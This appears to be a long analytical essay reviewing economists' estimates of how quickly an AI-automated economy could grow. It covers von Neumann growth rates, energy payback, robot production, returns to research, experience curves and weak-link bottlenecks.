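Firms chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive and capital had to last. In the third part of the series, Binder lets firms change their methods, but only to ones that somebody has already used or that need no new technology. Without workers, firms no longer need offices, personnel departments or drivers' cabs. The average plant moves closer to the best plants in its industry. Machines become cheaper and less durable, because in an economy that doubles every year, there would be a billion times as much capital by the time a machine built to last thirty years wore out.

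If robots supply labour cheaply, older production methods also become attractive again. For seventy years, American manufacturers have replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. Binder finds that the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 as a result. A steelworks with fifty robot workers and simple machinery may be a better investment than one with five robot workers and far more machinery.

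Together, these changes bring Binder's central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the gain from removing space and services that exist only for people. The gain from less durable machines is much less certain. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, and no measurements support those estimates.

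The fourth part concerns energy, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies as the tightest limit with current technology. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on. If an electrified economy got its power from today's solar panels, the payback time for electricity would be about 1.6 years, so growth could not exceed 0.64 a year. Including every other industry's needs lowers the limit to 0.48 a year.

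With today's fuels and no spending on human workplaces, the same calculation gives 1.15 a year. Free energy would raise this only to about 1.5, because steelworks and machine tools would then limit growth. Cheaper energy could therefore help a solar economy a great deal, but would help a fossil-fuelled one much less.

Binder then estimates how fast a power system could copy itself if engineers designed it for that purpose, after decades of further development. He describes thin solar panels that last one year instead of twenty-five, with just enough wiring and storage. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, such a system would return the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories that make the parts, and the delays between them, he gets doubling times of about ten days to a month.

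Binder's design, which he worked out with Claude's help, uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also gives a speed limit only for the power system. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he says they could plausibly be tighter constraints.

### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar get about a year from two shorter calculations. The first divides the physical capital US manufacturers used in 2022 by the value they produced. Davidson and Hadshar put these at $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, figures they attribute to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the result is about two years. They expect AI control to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the labour they left out, so they estimate roughly a year or less.

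Both figures are given in billions but must be meant in trillions. Binder's total for private plant and equipment, from the same bureau, is about $27 trillion. Manufacturing would account for a plausible fifth of that at $5.4 trillion, but only one part in 5,000 at $5.4 billion. The error affects both numbers equally, so the ratio is still right.

This ratio is a payback time, however, and the doubling time is shorter if new machines are put to use immediately. Capital that produces 48% of its own value each year would double in 1.4 years without wear, or in 1.7 years if 8% of it wore out annually. Both are somewhat longer than Binder's 1.1 years for free labour, which is reasonable, since manufacturing is only part of the system he models. The two results are not independent evidence, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the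 approach.

The second calculation assumes that perfect humanoid robots suddenly become available. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of existing factory space. Doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks, which would cost much more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would also do the office work involved in making robots. They give this method less weight.

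They are right to do so, since the doubling time in Binder's economy is about a year even with a six-week payback for robots. Their own conclusions also vary, from an initial doubling time on the order of a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

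Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines could eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, using animals as a guide to the maximum speed. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A commenter on the Forethought note thought this estimate was too slow and questioned why evolution should set the upper limit. The analogy shows that physical systems with brains can copy themselves that quickly, but it is weaker evidence about systems that also have to make steel and microchips.

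### How many humanoids could factories make?

Long before a whole economy could copy itself, robot makers would have to increase production from a very low level. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years, making demand nearly unlimited. They use the growth of comparable products, the time needed to build factories and the supply of components to estimate how quickly production could increase.

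Accounts of Epoch's estimate differ. One gives 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, or perhaps 10 million if everything goes well. Binder, who uses Epoch's work to check his own robot numbers, gives 5 to 15 million under aggressive assumptions about demand. Wang reports in *Controls, Drives & Automation* that manufacturers made over 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before. They would have to double output about every eight months to reach 3 million in 2030, or about every six months to reach 15 million.

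A tenfold rise in one year makes such rates look less far-fetched, but only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment. Component makers would also have to expand just as fast, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many critical and costly parts as still at an early stage for large-scale production.

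Building three million robots a year would not show that robots were copying themselves, because people in ordinary factories could build that many, just as they build far more cars. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, a year's output would replace 12 million of the world's more than three billion workers.

### Can machines do all the work, and at what cost?

The von Neumann rate is based on the assumption of full automation, which is far beyond present industrial robots. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm that only welds the same joint on a car frame, thousands of times. An input-output table can show how much labour a steelworks pays for, but not whether a machine could learn to do that work, such as relining the furnace.

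Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he adds that they may be right. He claims that if it does happen, shortages of machines, ore or building time will not keep growth in single digits. His claim does not require machines to do every job, because the growth rate depends mainly on mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities. People could keep working in law and babysitting without slowing growth, but tasks in those four industries that still needed people could slow it.

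The cost of the computing that the machines would need is uncertain too. Binder bases it on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could plausibly lie anywhere in a range spanning four orders of magnitude. With plants running round the clock, a table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that making both robots and chips ten times as expensive would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen. That would still be extraordinary growth, but the table suggests a significant slowdown, whereas Binder writes in his essay that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. He accepts that the drag could be strong if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, but expects it to be brief because computing costs are falling.

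### Fixed methods, measured in dollars

Input-output tables record dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours. This is less of a problem than it seems, because if the price of steel doubled for every buyer, all the entries for steel would change together and the von Neumann rate would stay the same. Binder also thinks the tables are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely.

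Problems arise when one category contains different things, because the tables give only an average cost for the machinery, skills and suppliers in each industry. They imply that the next factory will be like the average existing one, and they don't show when a small supplier inside a large category has no room to expand. Coarser categories can also make growth look slower by averaging fast-growing industries with slow ones. The US rate is 0.61 with 398 industries and 0.54 with 45.

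Binder recounts that in 1945 Wassily Leontief, who had developed the method in the 1930s, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but Leontief was projecting five years ahead for an economy that still employed people, while Binder's calculation raises machinery's share of output sixteenfold and removes the workers. Binder argues that firms that are free to change their methods will pick better ones, so holding methods fixed should make the estimate too low. That argument doesn't apply when a shortage forces firms to change their methods.

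### Could chip plants keep up?

Such a shortage is most likely in chips. A new chip plant takes years to build, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, depends on its own specialised suppliers. The tables leave out these limits, since they imply that twice the spending on chips buys twice the chips.

Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth. In a reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, he argues that chips account for only a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that if plants take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them at once. He adds that he has not investigated the matter in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger category in his tables.

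The first reason is weak, because an input can be cheap and still have no substitute. The second is stronger, at least in the long run. If a plant takes four years to build and output has to double every two, firms need to start four times as many plants now as today's demand requires. This is possible, but they would also need four times as many printing machines, and the firms that make lenses and lasers for those machines would have to expand years earlier still. Older types of chip are easier to make in quantity, so much would depend on whether robots could manage with them.

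In his reply, Binder also distinguishes between an economy that has already arranged itself for growth and one in the first few years after full automation. Chipmaking could have expanded along with everything else in the first, but chip plants could easily be the scarcest thing in the second. His case is much stronger for the economy already arranged for growth.

### Who would want all this?

An economy that doubles its output every year needs some use for the extra output. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, without counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so at one doubling a year it would take less than four years once the transition was over. Further growth at that pace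 would require people to want far more than the wealthy have now, or owners to build for other reasons.

Binder expects rivalry to be one of those reasons. Suppose two countries start level and could each grow at 0.80 a year. Binder points out that if one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. The extra output could be weapons as easily as houses. Regulation would face the same difficulty, because a country that banned the robots could not stop its neighbours from building them. In an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he discussed why competition makes such restraint unstable.

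Rivalry would give governments a motive to pursue very fast growth, but such motives have not always prevailed. States also sign treaties, protect landscapes and answer to voters who want to consume some of what the economy makes. Binder's figure of 0.32 a year, which allows for consumption, assumes a planner with fixed preferences, and nobody knows what a society would choose if deferring consumption for a year could double its wealth.

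### Possible is not the same as likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of that interview, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the growth rate depends on four conditions: machines can do the work, they can do it without using too much computing, chip plants keep pace, and the countries involved want the output and permit it. If each condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold with a probability of 24%. The percentages are only illustrative, but an outcome can easily be unlikely even when each of its conditions seems likely. Binder would put the last condition well above 70%, since he thinks some country would always agree to it. On the first, he writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

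## When would growth speed up instead of merely compounding?

When machines copy themselves with fixed technology, their number grows by the same percentage every year, so in Binder's economy the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would already have dramatic effects. But each doubling takes less time than the last only if technology improves as the economy expands and further improvements don't become too hard to find.

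### The research equation

Economists often describe technological progress with a single equation. If *A* is the level of a technology, such as the amount of useful AI work that one chip can do, and *R* is the research effort that goes into it, then

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, each time the technology level doubles, the same researchers can achieve only half the percentage growth.

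If the number of human researchers grows by 4% a year, the technology eventually grows by λ/β times 4% a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling its software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then becomes *A*^(λ − β), which increases over time if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. One doubling of the technology now doubles the research effort, which brings λ/β more doublings, so the returns to research are also the loop gain.

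The table shows three cases with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | Same length | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Even at λ = 0.8, the technology becomes a thousand times better in twenty years. Progress slows but never ends, because the AI researchers keep working. At λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Economists call the end of that period a singularity, and something outside the equation would have to slow progress down by about then.

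### What research has returned so far

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The paper found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took more than 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. Over roughly forty years, density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the returns were about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Chips are an extreme case. According to figures Forethought takes from the same paper, the returns are only about a third for the US economy as a whole and between 0.1 and 0.5 in agriculture.

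If these numbers held for AI researchers, AI that did all the research on chips would pass the threshold easily, while AI that did all the research on crops would fall well short. The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 3% less time.

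AI software is much closer to the threshold. Published estimates of its returns run from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, partly because people disagree about what counts as research effort. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has doubled about 1.6 times a year. If research effort had doubled every year, the returns would be 1.6. If it had grown as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, they would be 0.9. The efficiency and computing stock data cover different periods, so neither figure is a proper estimate, but counting chips instead of people is enough to move the result across the threshold.

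Chips also matter because researchers need them to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In the paper's basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading AI systems, they were not, and a software loop on a fixed set of chips would stall as more and more AI researchers waited to use them.

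The measured improvement in software may be misleading. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests that most of it may come from better training data. He adds that much of it may come from a handful of changes that help more as models grow, rather than a steady stream of new algorithms. If so, some of the progress credited to research came from companies using more chips, and AI researchers without more chips could not repeat it. Ho also thinks some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them would make the loop look stronger. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments would now teach us more than further analysis.

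### When more researchers no longer help

In the research equation, doubling *R* speeds progress up by the same proportion however large *R* already is, so with enough researchers, a technology could improve at any speed. Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to develop it first.

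Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that allow researchers to divide up their work and combine the results. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them at the same time. This can weaken or stop acceleration. For example, suppose λ = 1.2, β = 1, and each doubling of the technology doubles the number of AI researchers. If the number who can usefully work at once also doubles, each doubling of the technology takes 13% less time than the last. If that number rises by only 87%, each doubling takes about 5% less time. If it rises by 78%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less than that, growth slows down.

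AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. Some calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones, and adding researchers helps only if they can come up with different things worth doing.

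Trammell points out that AI could speed up research not only by adding more copies but also by making each copy better at judging which experiments to run. He thinks that the difficulty of parallelizing research has rarely been the main limit in the past, so we can learn little about it from historical data. If AI software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, that would be evidence against an explosion on fixed inputs. Faster improvement would not settle the question, because the limit might appear only when the number of researchers grew far beyond anything tried so far. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

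### Several technologies at once

AI depends on both software and chips, and progress in one can help research on the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a network of technologies accelerates. In a much simpler example than the paper's, suppose that AI does all the research on software, with returns of 0.7, and on chips, with returns of 0.5. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, but better software and better chips both increase the amount of AI research, and their effects multiply. A 1% increase in AI research improves software by 0.7% and chips by 0.5%, which together increase AI research by about another 1.2%. Growth accelerates because this second increase is larger than the first.

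Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips. If the returns in the example were only 0.5 and 0.3, the technological loop would have a gain of 0.8. Suppose AI also does enough of the economy's other work that a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by 0.3%, and that firms spend a fixed share of output on chips. The number of chips then also rises by 0.3%, which brings the total gain to 1.1. In their model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

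When AI does only part of a sector's work, that sector contributes correspondingly less. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research brings the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods. Much of this difference comes from the very high returns that Bloom and his co-authors found for chips. With returns of five, automating just over a fifth of chip research would be enough even in the simple case above, without any contribution from other sectors.

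The 13% also depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Under this assumption, if AI does a fifth of the tasks and becomes a thousand times more productive at them, output quadruples. But if nothing can substitute for the other tasks and each takes as long as before, doing a fifth of the work instantly raises output by only a quarter. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. So 13% automation could be enough under favourable assumptions, though that is no reason to expect growth to explode as soon as AI does an eighth of all work.

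In the same calculation, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate without causing an explosion. That would be a weak loop, and it would be as hard to detect in the statistics as any other loop.

Growth just above the threshold would be hard to recognise too. At λ = 1.02 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.4% less time than the last. If the first took a year, the tenth would take about ten and a half months, a difference that measurement error could easily hide, and the singularity would be 73 years away. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that near the threshold it may take "many decades" for output to run away. Further above it, things could move much faster. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that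 leaves out bottlenecks. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

### Cheaper machines build machines faster

Growth in a physical economy can also speed up when its machines become cheaper to make, because halving their cost roughly doubles the growth rate. An experience curve shows how much a product's unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles.

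If costs halve with every three doublings, each doubling cuts costs by about 21%, and the next takes 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine and a half months and the third seven and a half. Mathematically, even an endless series of these doublings would fit within about 4.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar wanted to use an experience curve for robots but found no trustworthy data, so they looked at other industries. The only figure for robots in Forethought's note, one doubling for each halving of cost, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. Halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 5 in a group of mostly electrical ones, 2 to 10 in energy and 1 to 10 in chemicals. For the US economy as a whole, it took about three. They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times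 before its growth rate doubles, a range that leaves out the slower energy and chemical products.

The table shows how much the choice matters if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings in total | Formal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
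| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| Costs never fall | 1.00 | 10 years | None |

Growth accelerates in every case where costs fall at all. This is probably the best reason for Davidson and MacAskill's view, in Forethought's podcast, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. AI that improves its own software on a fixed set of chips accelerates only if returns to research are above 1. Robots that build robots sustain their growth without any improvement, so any return above zero makes it accelerate. Copying is also more reliable than research. Trammell points out that doubling the inputs can always double the goods produced, because we can do the same thing twice, whereas a second research team may only discover what the first one already knows.

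The lower threshold applies only if machines do almost all the work. Today, 1% more machines and buildings might raise output by only 0.4%, because people still have to operate them. If equipment costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production, cheaper equipment would add about 0.33%. The total is 0.73%, well below 1%, so growth from this source alone would fade. With the same experience curve, the direct contribution from 1% more machines and buildings would have to rise from 0.4% to about 0.67% before growth could accelerate. Industry can therefore follow experience curves for a century, as many sectors have, without explosive growth.

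### Would AI follow the engineers' curve?

Every experience curve in the Forethought note comes from an economy with human engineers and fairly slow growth, and an automated economy might, for several reasons, not follow these curves.

Costs may have fallen because time passed rather than because factories produced more. If a product's output doubled every five years while scientists elsewhere cut its cost by 4.5% a year, its cost would halve with every three doublings of output, even though producing more did nothing to lower it. If robots then doubled output every year while the scientists worked at their old pace, each doubling would lower costs by 4.5% instead of 21%. Davidson and Hadshar partly answer this by assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, which they consider roughly reasonable because there would be twice as many robots to learn from. AI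 could supply the researchers, but Trammell's robot factory raises the question of whether they could finish their work in a fifth of the time.

Old industries also start with a great deal of accumulated experience. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so their cumulative production can double many times within a few years. By contrast, if steel output has grown by 3% a year for a long time, all the steel ever made equals about 33 years of current output. Even if output began doubling every year, that total would take more than four and a half years to double once. By then, the simple calculation in which the doubling time halves every three doublings would almost have reached its singularity. Since metals, buildings and machine tools largely set an automated economy's doubling time, acceleration could start several years later than one would estimate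 from the robot figures.

Past cost reductions also often came from saving labour, whereas a fully automated economy has to save on equipment. The US von Neumann growth rate has fallen since 1947 even though costs fell in many industries, which shows how different these goals are. Engineers who no longer had to save labour could work on saving capital instead, and might find easy improvements that nobody had needed before. But we can't tell from the historical curves how many there are.

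AI might also learn more from each robot than people do. In the comments on Forethought's note, one reader suggested that the curve should be steeper for a superintelligent AI, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. Davidson thought a one-time gain was more likely. If AI learned ten times as much from every unit, the economy might reach a doubling time of one month with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and would then continue along the same curve. The reader replied by questioning whether ten-year-olds making robots with their parents' money would need only ten times as much practice to match Tesla.

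If costs halve every three doublings, a one-time tenfold increase in experience would cut them by a little over half, and each later doubling would still take 0.79 times as long as the one before. If AI instead made costs halve every one and a half doublings, each doubling would take 0.63 times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one year, growth would then reach its formal limit in 2.7 years instead of 4.8. In practice, AI would probably keep improving while the robot industry grew, and a series of one-time gains would be hard to distinguish from a steeper learning curve.

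### How short could a doubling get?

Physical constraints would stop the acceleration before the formal limit. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could be doubling by then, starting from the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If 5% of it powered humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them, a billion times the 100,000 the estimate starts with. The two then extend the experience curve over this whole increase, beginning with a doubling time of one year. If the doubling time halves with every five doublings, it falls to a few days. If it halves with every three, it falls to a few hours, and if it halves with every one, to less than a second.

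Nobody can build a robot in under a second, so the last figure mainly shows that the curve cannot hold for that long. The starting point is also a problem, because the one-year doubling time describes an entire automated industry, which cannot grow a billionfold on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar see room for energy use to rise by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. Applying the same method to an increase in the middle of that range gives final doubling times that are still very short, but are weeks or months instead of hours or days. The final doubling takes about ten weeks if the doubling time halves every five doublings, and about three and a half weeks if it halves every three.

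The comparison with fruit flies and rats gives a separate estimate, a doubling time of days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar exclude bacteria, some of which double within hours, as too simple to build complicated machines. In the comments on Forethought's note, Davidson agreed that evolution need not set the upper limit. He added that the true limit could also be slower, because fruit flies may not be able to rebuild an economy. In comments on the note on another site, one reader suggested that the energy payback time of solar panels also limits growth. Another replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two, so the limit comes from today's panels rather than physics. Duckweed shows that sunlight is sufficient for very fast growth, but unlike an industrial economy, it does not have to make steel.

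A limit on building time would matter much sooner. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to six months after three doublings, or about two and a half years. If a new factory still took six months to build, growth could hardly accelerate further, however cheap the robots had become. The economy would keep doubling perhaps twice a year until builders could put up factories faster.

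Consumption would also slow the process. Davidson notes that people today consume about 80% of output and reinvest only 20%, whereas the estimate of robot doubling times assumes they reinvest all of it. If people kept consuming the same share, he calculates, each doubling would take five times as long. The first would then take about five years, and the formal limit would move from 4.8 years to 24. That would leave much more time for bottlenecks to appear and for governments to decide how much of this growth they want.

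## Would the work that still needs people hold the loop back?

Most calculations of a growth explosion assume that machines do nearly all research and production. If some tasks still need people, output also depends on how many people there are and how well other inputs can replace their work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much firms shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and firms respond by using 5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, an input that gets cheaper also takes a smaller share of spending.

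### How a weak link limits output

Suppose a product takes two equally important tasks, making parts and assembling them. If *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task done, compared with today, output is

*Y* = (½*a*^ρ + ½*b*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If part-making becomes 100 times more productive and assembly stays as it was, output becomes 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98 times what it was. A millionfold improvement in part-making would still not quite double it. The table gives the rise in output for other elasticities.

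| Elasticity | One task 10 times more productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | No limit |

Davidson and colleagues' figure of 13% is based on an elasticity of substitution of 1, the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If the elasticity is below 1, assembly is a weak link. The standard example, retold in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle and which better engines would not have saved.

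Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly, so they start from estimates of how readily capital replaces labour in general. One survey of the literature puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates should be upper limits, because a firm facing higher wages can also hand a whole task over to machines, which makes capital and labour seem easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The estimates support a value below 1 quite well, but they don't narrow it down much between 0 and 0.7.

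### Infinite software

Jones's best-known example concerns software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Suppose it became infinitely abundant overnight and nothing else changed. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to a set of tasks, unlimited amounts of those tasks multiply GDP by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calculates that infinite software raises GDP by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is only 0.9%. They also apply the formula to all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP, and get a gain of 18% (19% with less rounding). According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives 19% for half of the economy's inputs, which is what the formula yields at an elasticity of 0.2.

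Computers have already come close to the experiment. Jones points out that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s without being 100 million times more productive, because we still have to decide what to compute. The share of business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but Jones and Tonetti find that it has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. (The economist William Nordhaus has built tests for an approaching growth explosion on the same principle.)

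The formula gives small gains partly because it holds other things fixed. In the cognitive-work example, half the workforce loses its work and nobody takes another job. If all the displaced workers moved into physical work, doubling the labour there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. If machines also became unlimited in the tasks they already do, output would be 3.2 times as large. The 2% share also covers only the tasks software does today. A program that could do an accountant's whole job would take over tasks that the national accounts now count as labour, so the relevant share of GDP would grow as AI improved.

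### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti study past automation by dividing production into tasks that either machines or people can do. Firms switch a task to machines once machines become as cheap as workers, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the task then improves as fast as machines do. TFP growth therefore equals the growth from improvements in people's work and other sources, plus the capital share multiplied by how much faster machines' productivity grows each year than people's. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, that is −0.1% plus 0.35 times 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

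They then ask what would have happened if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, while the machines kept improving at their historical rate. Machine work would have become increasingly abundant relative to human work, and its share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

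The 87% depends on knowing how many tasks firms have automated, and no official statistics record this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI system that searches for sources and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry. People had to be able to do each task, and it had to exist already at the start of the period. The system then estimated how far firms had automated each task in successive decades. For private business, the average rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

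Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. In their printed instructions for the car industry, they ask the system to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, a slip that may not matter. The automation rate does matter. If the true rate is half as high, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the data no longer show that machines have improved much faster. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. The elasticity matters less, since the loss would still be at least 57% with an elasticity of 0.1.

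They also needed to assume that firms automate the tasks with high labour costs first, at least on average. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. The assumption is plausible as a tendency, but they have not yet tested it in their data.

### Two simulations of the coming decades

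To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and the ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They call this a flywheel, and it is a full self-improvement loop. They set the returns to research at a third, the figure Bloom and his co-authors found for the whole US economy.

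One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
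| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Unbounded income | Not this century | Around 2060 |

The loop gain in the table is the paper's measure of increasing returns, and it works like the gain of a feedback loop. With population growing by 1% a year, a gain of 0.95 eventually leads to growth of 0.95%/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. A gain of 0.90 would lead to only 9%. But the economy approaches 19% so slowly that in 2060 people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the faster simulation, income becomes infinite after about 40 years, because weak links slow the loop. A simple equation with the same gain and no weak links would get there in 23 years.

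Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people always keep 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, growth is practically the same in all three for the next 75 years, so for decades we could not tell which one we were in, even with perfect growth statistics.

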